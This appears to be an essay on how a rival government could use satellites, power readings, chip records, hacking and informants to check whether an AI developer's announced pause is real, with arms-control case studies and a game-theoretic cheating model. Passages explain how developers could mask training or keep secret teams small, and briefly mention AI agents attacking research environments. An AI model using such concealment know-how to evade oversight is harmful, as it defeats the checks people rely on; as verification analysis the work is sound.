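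Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded their biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the 1970s and presented as a civilian developer of vaccines and medicines. American satellites could photograph its institutes, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, so analysts could not tell from the photographs what the institutes were doing.

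The best clue that the Soviet Union still had a biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, and by the mid-1980s the Reagan administration was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological programme. Some outside scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the meat story was plausible. The administration had also hurt its credibility by accusing the Soviets and their allies of using toxins in South-East Asia. Meselson and others concluded that the "yellow rain" cited as evidence was mostly bee droppings. The administration was right about the Soviet biological programme, but people had good reasons to doubt the accusation at first.

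In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a work trip to France. He told British intelligence about a network of supposedly civilian institutes working on weapons, including a strain of plague that antibiotics could not cure. The programme he described was far larger than Western agencies had thought. His was a single account, and defectors sometimes exaggerate so that their hosts will value them, but he had helped to run the programme and could explain what went on inside buildings that satellites had only shown from above.

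The British and American governments raised Pasechnik's claims with Gorbachev in private, much as Carnegie and Carson would expect, because both had other agreements with Moscow to protect. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything and hid what they could. In 1992 Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States and confirmed the main points of Pasechnik's account. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the same year that the programme had continued in breach of the convention. Western agencies had suspected a violation, but for well over a decade they had missed the programme's scale and most of its organisation.

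Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues assumed the American renunciation of 1969 was a lie. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no sign of a programme. The president had announced the halt and the United States had destroyed its stocks, which was about as convincing as a halt can be without inspections. Alibek and his colleagues still disbelieved it, perhaps because they were secretly breaking the same promise and found it easy to imagine the Americans doing so too.

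### Iraq and the assumption of concealment

During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, regularly inspected the facilities that Iraq had declared, but it had little means of finding undeclared ones. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite these inspections. American intelligence had not grasped the extent of the programme either.

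After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the biological and chemical disarmament and to work with the IAEA on the nuclear side. Iraq kept hiding elements of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one. In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan over a family dispute, and inspectors then learned how much they had missed.

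American analysts could reasonably conclude from all this that a clean report from Iraq was worth little. But the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, established that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. It also found that Saddam had planned to resume them once the UN lifted its sanctions. US agencies nevertheless judged in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they based these judgements almost entirely on presumption. The analysts thought Iraq so skilled at concealment that they did not expect direct evidence, so the lack of it did not trouble them.

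This reasoning is more defensible than it looks in hindsight. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an analyst starts 90% sure that Iraq is continuing its programme. Three independent clean reports, each as good as the technician's, should lower that only to about 57%. If the analyst also believes that Iraqi concealment is nearly perfect, no number of clean reports will change the estimate much. The analysts' serious mistake in 2002 was to express high confidence without telling readers how much of it came from their starting assumption.

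They also had what looked like fresh evidence. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans passed on his claims but did not let the CIA question him until 2004. Other sources seemed to support him, but American intelligence had already identified one of them as a fabricator. The case for the laboratories therefore depended almost entirely on Curveball, who later admitted he had made the story up. Analysts also reported increased activity at suspected chemical weapons sites. The presidential commission that examined the failure found that activity may have appeared to increase only because satellites were photographing the sites more often.

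In 1995, Hussein Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. Intelligence agencies gave this claim much less weight than what he revealed about Iraq's past deceit. They had some reason to discount it, since he had recently been in charge of that deceit.

### UN inspectors and American spies

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on earlier research and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, argue that he obstructed inspectors in Iraq chiefly because he feared for his own safety. The obstruction made Iraq look like a state with weapons to hide. Throughout the 1990s, the United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had agents on inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had also used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi military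 communications.

The trouble was greatest at Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them. But Saddam also lived in them, and a search could show an assassin how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing Iraq's weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

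Some American analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting his regime, but senior officials took his refusals to cooperate with inspectors as evidence that he had weapons. They should have asked how he would behave if he had none. He would probably have refused anyway, because the CIA was inside the inspection teams. American spying had therefore made his refusals weak evidence that he had weapons.

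UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and searched for almost four months. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. His finding relied on access Iraq had agreed to, and it was correct, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later.

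Scholars disagree about whether inspections could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in a study that Coe and Vaynman cite, argue that they could not. Coe and Vaynman reply that a sufficiently intrusive system could have satisfied Washington, and that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site continuously. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group did settle the question, at modest cost compared with the war, but it did so after an invasion had removed the government that was refusing access. Coe and Vaynman are more persuasive in their broader claim that, once the programmes had stopped, Saddam would have had little reason to refuse inspectors if he had not feared that they would help to overthrow him.

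### Iran's halt in 2003

The Iranian case is unusual because American intelligence found a pause that Iran had never claimed. Iran has always denied having a nuclear weapons programme, so it could not announce that it had stopped one without contradicting itself. In 2003, after secret nuclear sites were exposed, it publicly agreed to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. But it said nothing about weapon design work.

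In 2005 US agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, but two years later they changed their view. The New York Times reported at the time that the agencies had obtained notes of discussions among Iranian military officials, some of whom complained bitterly that their superiors had shut down the weapons design work in late 2003. Analysts also examined whether Iran had planted the material to mislead them.

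*Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* was a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. The government published the main findings in December 2007. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, but only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. Two of the bodies involved, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme. A judgement about an AI pause would also need to assess separately whether work stopped, whether all of it stopped and whether it has restarted, because good evidence that a developer stopped in September is much weaker evidence that it was still stopped in November.

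Much of the dispute that followed was about a footnote, in which the agencies defined the "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design work and secret uranium conversion and enrichment, leaving out Iran's declared enrichment. Critics replied that making the fissile material is the hardest part of building a bomb, and that Iran was still enriching uranium openly. The footnote was clear, but many people saw only the headline. President George W. Bush complained in his memoirs that the estimate had made military action much harder to justify.

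Other governments doubted that the halt had lasted. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, accepted that Iran had stopped for a time in 2003 but thought it had probably resumed. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. The estimate's definition of a weapons programme included secret enrichment, so the critics had a fair point, but the discovery did not show that Iran had gone back to designing a weapon.

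Later evidence supports most of the 2007 judgement. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents Israel released indicate that Iranian officials closed the main programme in 2003 but planned to continue some of its research under other names.

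In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he had suspended in 2003. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities that June, saying Iran was moving towards a bomb, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Israel may have thought that even a small chance of missing a violation was too dangerous.

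### The sources that settled each case

The cases contain errors in both directions, and Iraq supplied one of each.

| Case | What the watching side believed | What proved true | Type of error | Decisive source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear testing, 1958–61 | US agencies could not tell; the Pentagon planned for secret tests | No known Soviet tests until September 1961, apart from possible very small ones | No firm finding; Pentagon leaned towards a false alarm | The Soviet announcement, then Soviet test records |
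| Soviet biological weapons, 1972–89 | US agencies suspected a violation but underestimated it | The Soviets ran a very large programme | Partly missed violation | Pasechnik, later confirmed by Alibek |
| American biological weapons after 1969 | Soviet officials thought the programme continued | It had stopped | False alarm | Soviet visits to American sites in 1991 |
| Iraqi nuclear programme before 1991 | Inspectors and US agencies missed its extent | Iraq came close to a weapon | Missed violation | Inspections after the war, then documents that emerged after Kamel's defection |
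| Iraqi weapons programmes, 1996–2003 | US agencies thought they continued | Iraq had suspended them | False alarm | Searches after the invasion |
| Iranian weapons programme after 2003 | US agencies thought it had halted | The main effort had halted; some work continued | Largely correct; scope disputed | Reported notes of Iranian officials' discussions, later IAEA findings and stolen documents |

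People and documents from inside the programmes, along with physical access, did much more to settle these cases than satellites and other national technical means, which were never enough by themselves. But the watching governments had little control over when they got this evidence. Pasechnik and Kamel both left for their own reasons, and the Iraq Survey Group could search freely only because of a war.

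The Iranian case is the only one in which an intelligence service found a real halt while it was still going on and judged it largely correctly, and even then it took about four years. The Iranian officials' notes were persuasive because the officials were apparently complaining to each other about an order they disliked and had no reason to think Americans would read them. A developer's public announcement cannot be as persuasive, because the developer knows its rivals are reading it. An intelligence service checking an AI pause would do better to find out whether the developer's researchers were complaining in private about training runs they could not start.

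## What spies and sensors could learn about a paused AI developer

Suppose a developer announces that it has stopped training its best models and letting them use tools, much as OpenAI did in September 2026. It still answers questions from more than a billion people a week with models already released. A rival government wants to know whether the pause is real. It has satellites, hackers and informants, but no right to enter the developer's buildings.

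Researchers who study AI verification have mostly worked on how to find data centres or training runs forbidden by an international agreement. Many of their methods are also useful for checking a pause, but finding a working data centre would not show that a developer had broken its pause, because a paused developer's data centres remain in place and most keep running.

### Satellite and heat imagery

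A large AI data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. Its chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends around the building or across the roof, near rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They base this on a single test, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. They add that intelligence agencies may do better.

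Epoch AI publishes power estimates for 96 AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units and fans at a site, work out how much heat they could remove, and infer how much power the computers inside could use. They check the result against building permits and company statements where they can. By these estimates, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Epoch also lists under Anthropic's name, is the largest at 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW.

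These figures are capacities. Epoch's page describes New Carlisle as "drawing" 1,037 MW, but it also notes that data centres like these typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, which would be about 620 to 830 MW for New Carlisle. That range is wider than the entire 170 MW capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia. If Anthropic stopped all training at New Carlisle, Epoch's estimate would not change, because the site would have just as many cooling units as before.

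The capacity estimates are rough. Epoch thinks about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Abilene, it had six estimates of the power each building could use, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Satellites can show a little about whether a data centre is in use as well. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, analysts took coloured smears in the satellite pictures, left by turning fans, as a sign that buildings were running. They also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and, at one building, noticed cars parked outside. Analysts could probably use such signs to tell a working building from one that was switched off. But the fans cool the chips whatever the chips are computing, so they don't show what kind of work is being done. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that analysts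 cannot tell from a picture how fast the fans are turning, so they would struggle to see even a large fall in use.

Satellites may also miss a short pause. In early November, Epoch had seven high-resolution pictures of Horinger, the latest from August. A government with its own satellites can take many more, but it would still need clear skies during a pause that might last only 11 days.

A data centre's heat output tracks its electricity use more closely than its number of fans does. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think infrared images are especially promising for finding hidden data centres, because so much heat is difficult to mask. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite that can map heat in patches as small as 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful detail at that resolution but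 leaves the testing to future research. Heat images might reveal that a developer had shut a site down, but they would not show whether active chips were training a model or answering customers, since chips get hot doing either.

Satellites are much better at checking a halt in construction. Epoch could see that work on the second phase of Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin had paused in January 2025. That April, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, which had permits for 15. xAI began to remove the extra ones after residents complained, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. A rival could check from orbit, with some confidence, a developer's promise to stop building data centres, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made such a promise in 2026.

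### Electricity use

A rival could estimate how much computing a data centre was doing from how much electricity it was using. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could get the electricity figures by stealing data from the grid operator or by placing its own measuring devices. They warn that such measurements may only be precise enough to catch large violations.

Some of the numbers here are invented. The developer in the example might have 1,000 MW of capacity and normally use 700 MW. If serving customers takes 44% of the 700 MW, the share one estimate gave for OpenAI, the developer uses about 310 MW for customers and 390 MW for training and other research. The pause stops work that was using 250 MW. The developer then uses 90 MW to test its safeguards and 60 MW for extra monitoring. The extra monitoring takes about a fifth as much power as serving customers, which is close to the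 ratio OpenAI reported in August. The developer's total use falls from 700 MW to 600 MW.

At 600 MW the developer is using 60% of its capacity, which is still within the range Epoch considers typical. A rival that had metered the sites for months might notice a 100 MW drop on the day of the announcement. This would be some evidence of a pause, though routine maintenance could also explain it. A rival that began metering after the announcement would learn almost nothing, because it would not know how much power the sites normally used.

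If the developer had left all the freed chips idle, its total power draw would have fallen to 450 MW, and the rival would almost certainly have noticed. But chips are expensive, so a developer would more likely use them for safety work or to serve its customers faster. A sincere pause can therefore look much like continued development from outside.

The pattern of electricity use may reveal more than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then wait for one another, so their demand for power rises and falls at the same time. Lockwood, in *training vs inference*, quotes a finding that training can change a site's power use by up to 37.5% of its capacity within two seconds, compared with up to 9% for inference. Inference also follows a daily rhythm, because customers use it less at night. A rival with second-by-second readings might see that a big training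 run had stopped, even if total power use barely changed.

Detecting AI training from swings in a site's power use would require readings from very close to the site, since a monthly electricity record would average the swings away. Many operators also smooth out the swings. According to BTW Media's *AI workload volatility raises data centre power waste*, they fill the dips in training with other useful work, or with dummy work that only burns power. They do this because the swings strain the equipment and the grid, so they would have reason to do it even if no foreign government were watching.

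Even if the rival detected training, it would not know which model the developer was training, and the announced pause covered only the best ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND. They think power readings may help to distinguish AI development from deployment, but are too coarse to check a ban on one particular type of development. OpenAI's August pause was a narrow ban of this kind.

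The rival also has to know which sites to watch. AI companies rent much of their compute from firms such as Amazon and Oracle, and Epoch says it often cannot tell who uses a data centre or how much of it they use. A drop in activity at the Abilene data centre might come from a pause by OpenAI or from something else.

If a developer did most of its training at one remote campus, a halt in training could show up more clearly there, unless the developer gave the chips other work. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* describes some separation of this kind, with training on large campuses and new inference sites nearer to cities. But McKinsey also expects inference to take more than half of all AI compute by 2030, so a halt would reduce a developer's total compute use by less than it would now.

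### Chip purchases and hidden sites

Records of chip sales can help a rival estimate what a developer or its host state could do if it were cheating. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs records for unexplained surges in imports and asking banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

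Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very comforting, since Epoch estimates that the whole Abilene site has the computing power of about a million H100s. A site that large would be very difficult to hide in practice, but Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owners are trying to conceal them.

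If the chips are roughly comparable, a hidden site in that range would have fewer than the 200,000 chips that Josh You thought a very large pretraining run would need, though it might be big enough for some reinforcement learning or for running a finished model. Hidden sites matter most if the rival suspects that the host state has taken over the paused work, because the developer in the example could cheat in the buildings everyone already knows about.

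A rival could learn very little about a short pause from chip purchases. A developer keeps its chips when it stops training, and Epoch assumes that about three months pass between the sale of a chip and its first use. If a developer claimed to have paused for a year and kept buying chips, a rival might grow suspicious, but a company with a billion users could need them to keep up with demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its compute without better information about who is getting chips, and proposes requiring sellers to know their customers. Customer records would show who was using the compute, though probably not which model they were training.

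A Chinese analyst would have an easier time learning about American data centres than an American analyst would learning about Chinese ones, because American sites produce public permits and company statements. Most of the sites in Epoch's database are in the United States. The database covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 78%. Epoch warns that it is less certain about a site's future where permits are not public.

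Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. In autumn 2026 he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that no existing technology could verify with confidence that China had stopped. He was talking about a future deal between Trump and Xi after an AI disaster, but his point applies even more strongly to a pause without a deal. He may be underrating what the intelligence services can do in secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether he is.

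### Intercepted messages and access to networks

A rival that had got into the developer's internal network might see which jobs were running and on which models. For the pause in the example, this would be far better evidence than anything a satellite could collect, because the rival could check it against the terms of the announcement. It might show that training of the best models had stopped while smaller models were still in training. It might also reveal a finished model that the developer had never announced, which no camera or electricity meter could do.

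Intercepted messages could be nearly as useful if, like the Iranian officials' notes, they recorded private complaints about a halt. They can also show why a developer paused and when its managers expect the pause to end. But people can only write about what they know, and most of a company's staff could sincerely believe in a pause that a few colleagues were breaking.

Published research contains almost nothing on how well these methods would work against an AI developer. Baker and colleagues include cyber and signals intelligence among the methods a state could use. Koopmanschap and Barten also mention signals intelligence and note that concealment can suppress the signals it relies on, but they do not estimate how small a site it could find. Intelligence agencies do not publish their success rates. Any claim about whether the American and Chinese services already know what is going on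 inside each other's laboratories is a guess.

An intruder sees only the systems he has entered. If he finds no forbidden training on one cluster, the developer may have moved it to another, or another company may be doing the work. The developer is also likely to improve its security. Baker and colleagues point out that better protection for model weights could make cyber intelligence harder to use for verification.

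This would have been a particular problem in September, when OpenAI paused to fix its security and resumed only after an overhaul. A foreign service with access to OpenAI's network could have lost that access during the pause it wanted to check. It would then have had to decide whether OpenAI had closed the gap for ordinary reasons or to hide something. OpenAI could not have treated the intruder as a harmless observer, because access to a list of training jobs may also be a step towards stealing the model's weights.

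### Human sources and whistleblowers

Building a large AI model takes many people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies had listed for three well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 people for GPT-4 (85 of them "core" contributors), not counting Microsoft staff. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 (222 core), and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini (712 core). These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the counts are not current, and the companies did not all define a contributor in the same way. The counts also leave out people such as data-centre maintenance staff, who might also notice something.

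The more people know about secret work, the more likely it is to leak. If *n* people know and each has a probability *q* of revealing it to the rival, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at an invented 0.5%, a project with 287 people would leak about 76% of the time, and one with 20 people about 10% of the time. This calculation assumes that people decide independently and that a small team is no more loyal than a large one. A manager would choose the 20 people carefully, so the small team's true chance of a leak would probably be lower.

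Human sources are better at confirming that ordinary work has stopped than at ruling out secret work. During a real pause, hundreds of people would know that their training runs had been frozen or that they had new jobs. Any of the engineers whom Anthropic moved to security work in 2026 could have told a foreign government that the move was real. But if 20 colleagues had been secretly training a model, an engineer who didn't know about it would have given the same answer.

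A whistleblower is an insider who volunteers information. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could attract more whistleblowers by offering money, legal help and anonymous ways to make contact. They model this on a programme run by the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. After three informants exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch, the bank paid $415 million to settle the case and the informants received $83 million.

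That programme works partly because the law protects employees who report to their own government. An American engineer who reported to Beijing would be more likely to go to prison, and a Chinese engineer who reported to Washington would run at least as great a risk. A developer's staff might instead tell a journalist or a domestic regulator that a pause was false, and the rival could then read about it. This may be the most realistic way for a whistleblower to help, but the rival cannot rely on it.

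### The six layers in the RAND paper

Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts to propose six "layers" of verification for large-scale AI. Each layer is a method that could, if fully developed, check compliance by itself. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat who defeats one should still have to defeat the others.

The first layer uses security features built into AI chips to record what the chips do. It would give the clearest view, but the technical problems are unsolved and the watching state may not trust the chips' makers. The second layer would use taps, which are attached devices that read the data passing between chips. The third would use sensors inside the data centre, such as power meters. Both could be added to existing chips, but both need more research, and the strongest taps would require new hardware.

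The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are relatively simple and states have used them before, though nobody knows how well they would work if employees were loyal or well rehearsed. National intelligence, the sixth layer, also has a long history, and a state may be able to use it without the other side's consent. But it is more adversarial and harder for third parties to check, and its effectiveness is unclear.

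A rival with only a public announcement to go on can use the sixth layer and perhaps a weak version of the fourth. The other layers require the watched side to give access to its sites or change its equipment, so the rival loses most of the protection the scheme was meant to provide. In the RAND paper, Baker and colleagues class satellite pictures and public information as supplements rather than layers, because they are too limited or too easy to get around. But they note that hiding a site from satellites can involve more contractors, and so more people who might talk.

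Calling intelligence a full layer seems generous, because its effectiveness is unclear and American agencies took about four years to recognise Iran's halt. The RAND paper, released without formal peer review, also considers the use of thousands of chips over several months. A rival should expect less from intelligence during a pause of a week or two.

### Automated research

Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI systems might take over much of the work of building AI, leaving fewer people who could reveal a violation. Anthropic's 141,000 cybersecurity test runs suggest that part of this change had already happened by 2026. The agents that attacked OpenAI's research environments during its September pause did work that once would have needed a team of human hackers.

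These examples show that a small group can now start a great deal of technical work, though not that either company could train a frontier model with 20 people. If a secret project that once needed 287 people came to need only 20, the rival's chance of hearing about it would fall from 76% to 10%, using the invented 0.5% chance per person.

Some people would probably remain. The RAND paper mentions managers, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and the people who oversee AI systems in use. The managers would know about a secret project, but they are also the most likely to have ordered it. A technician who replaces broken chips may not know what the chips were computing. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated researchers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A cheat could remove that training, but whoever did so could become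 a whistleblower. Without an agreement, the rival could not count on the developer to provide the training.

Automation also changes what the rival should look for. If agents do much of a developer's research, halting their use of tools may slow the developer as much as halting training, and would be even harder to see from outside. The evidence would mainly be in the records that agents leave on the company's machines. A foreign service would therefore depend more on breaking into the network as its human sources became less useful. Developers have the strongest reasons to prevent such break-ins, because they can also expose the model's weights.

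### What each source could confirm

The table leaves out pauses in releases because anyone can see those. The last column covers the developer described earlier, which has stopped training its best models and no longer lets them use tools, but still serves a billion people a week.

| Source | Could confirm | Could not confirm | What it would show in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | A halt in construction; the closure of a whole building | A halt in training or internal use at a site that is still running | Probably no change |
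| Heat imagery | A shutdown, and perhaps a large fall in use | Whether a warm building is training models or serving customers | Little change, unless training had its own site |
| Electricity use | A large fall in computing; with very frequent readings, perhaps the end of a big training run | Which model was in training; a halt in agents' use of tools | A modest fall that could have other causes |
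| Chip purchases | That a known owner has too few chips for a very large run | What existing chips are doing; any short pause | No change |
| Intercepted messages | That staff believe a pause is in force, and what they think it covers | That nobody is working without their knowledge | Support for the claim, if the right people were writing |
| Network access | That named training jobs or tools have stopped on the machines observed | That no work continues on other machines or at another company | The most direct evidence, for as long as access lasted |
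| Human sources and whistleblowers | That ordinary teams have stopped training or using a model | That no small secret team is at work | Good evidence about most staff, weak evidence about the rest |

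## Whether espionage alone can hold a pause together

A rival could use all of these sources and still not know whether a pause was complete. Spying could hold the pause together anyway, because the pausing side may decide not to cheat if it thinks it would probably get caught and would lose a lot if that happened.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of when this works. They wrote it about states that might arm in secret, but with a few changes it also describes a side that has agreed to pause AI development and a rival that wants that side to stay paused.

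### When spying is enough

In a "closed deal", the pausing side stops work and the rival gives it better terms in their other disputes. The rival checks that work has stopped only through its own intelligence collection. If it catches the pausing side cheating, the deal ends and both go back to racing or fighting.

Time runs in periods. In each one the pausing side can pay for secret work, which either succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the rival finds out at once, but by then the balance of power has shifted. If it fails, the rival may or may not detect the attempt. The deal can hold if

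δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

where

- δ is what a benefit next period is worth compared with the same benefit now (a little less than 1);
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds;
- τ is the chance that the rival detects secret work that has not yet succeeded;
- *k* is the cost of one period of secret work;
- *S* is what the two sides together gain by keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse;
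- *W* is what the pausing side could expect once its secret work had succeeded;
- *V* is what it could expect if the deal collapsed before that.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the likely gain from secret work minus its cost. The left side is the expected penalty. A cheater loses the deal if the secret work succeeds, because everyone then knows, or if the work fails and the rival detects it. *S* limits the penalty because it is the most the rival could offer for good behaviour and still prefer the deal to a race.

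The following numbers are invented. Suppose the two sides share benefits worth 1 each period. If δ is 0.95, the whole future stream is worth 20 today. A race would leave the rival with 14.5 and the pausing side with 4, and waste the remaining 1.5, so *S* is 1.5 and *V* is 4. A cheater that succeeded could expect 10, so *W* − *V* is 6. Each period of secret work costs 0.05.

If secret work has a 10% chance of success per period, the temptation is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.52. The penalty is 1.425 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which equals the temptation when τ is about 0.29.

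| Chance of success per period (λ) | Temptation to cheat | Detection chance needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 1.66 | No τ is high enough |

If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the rival could miss seven in ten failed attempts and still make cheating not worth the risk, which is a much lower standard than proof. Doubling the chance of success more than doubles the detection chance the rival needs. Above about 26%, even a rival that detects every failed attempt cannot sustain the deal, because the work succeeds too often before the rival can respond.

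Slow intelligence can be as bad as poor intelligence, because a period is in effect the time the rival needs to notice and react. If secret work had a 10% chance of success each month and the rival took four months to respond, the work would have about a 34% chance of succeeding in that time, and the deal would fail.

Holding *S* and *V* fixed while λ changes is a simplification, but a reasonable one if the rival would race or fight anyway without a deal. In their proofs, Coe and Vaynman also cover a rival that would tolerate the secret work. *V* can then depend on λ and *k*, and the deal saves only the cost of the work. At a 10% chance of success, that saving is worth about 0.34 instead of 1.5, and a cheater who stood to gain 6 would cheat even if detection were certain. A closed deal is therefore more likely to hold between two sides that expect an expensive race without it.

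Espionage is least able to hold a pause together when winning matters most. If President Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins, *W* − *V* is enormous and no realistic level of spying is enough. Daley (2026) similarly argues in *Proving the Negative* that if a large lead would last, the leader has little incentive to join any monitoring arrangement, because warning its rival would weaken the lead.

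### What agreed access adds, and what it costs

If spying cannot detect enough, the pausing side can let the rival see more. Coe and Vaynman call this an open deal. The condition for a closed deal still applies, with a higher τ and some adjustment to *S* and *V*. They show that if access revealed only whether the pausing side was cheating, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting cheating was. This result depends on their assumption that periods are short, so that little secret work can succeed before the rival reacts.

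Access usually does reveal more, and so an open deal has to meet a second condition. The rival must not do better by taking what it has learned and using it to race or attack. The pausing side must not do better by sending the monitors home and starting work openly. If *R* is what the rival could expect from a race or attack after using its access, the condition is

1 + δ*R* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

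In the example, the right side of the condition is the total value, 20. Without access, the rival could expect 14.5 from a race. If secret work has a 10% chance of success, access could raise that to about 15.45 before the condition failed. At 20%, the limit falls to about 14.85. So as secret work becomes more likely to succeed quickly, the rival needs more access, but the pausing side can safely give less.

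This is the transparency–security trade-off in mathematical form, and its severity depends on what the deal limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material with a ban on turning it into a weapon. Fissile material comes from a few large plants that produce it slowly, and inspectors can visit those without seeing much else. Weapon design work is small, fast and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to search military bases. The trade-off is also worse in a closed society, where inspectors can learn more that the government has kept hidden.

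The trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting military secrets can change. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on limiting intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites by moving at night. The Americans proposed inspections at any time and any place. Soviet officials refused, and the Americans eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

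When talks resumed in 1985, American negotiators sought less intrusive inspections. They proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. They knew the Soviets could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to cover up waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

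### The naval limits between the wars

The closest historical match for a closed deal is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their largest warships. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Cruisers, which were smaller and faster, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns wider than eight inches. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added further limits, but neither treaty provided for inspectors.

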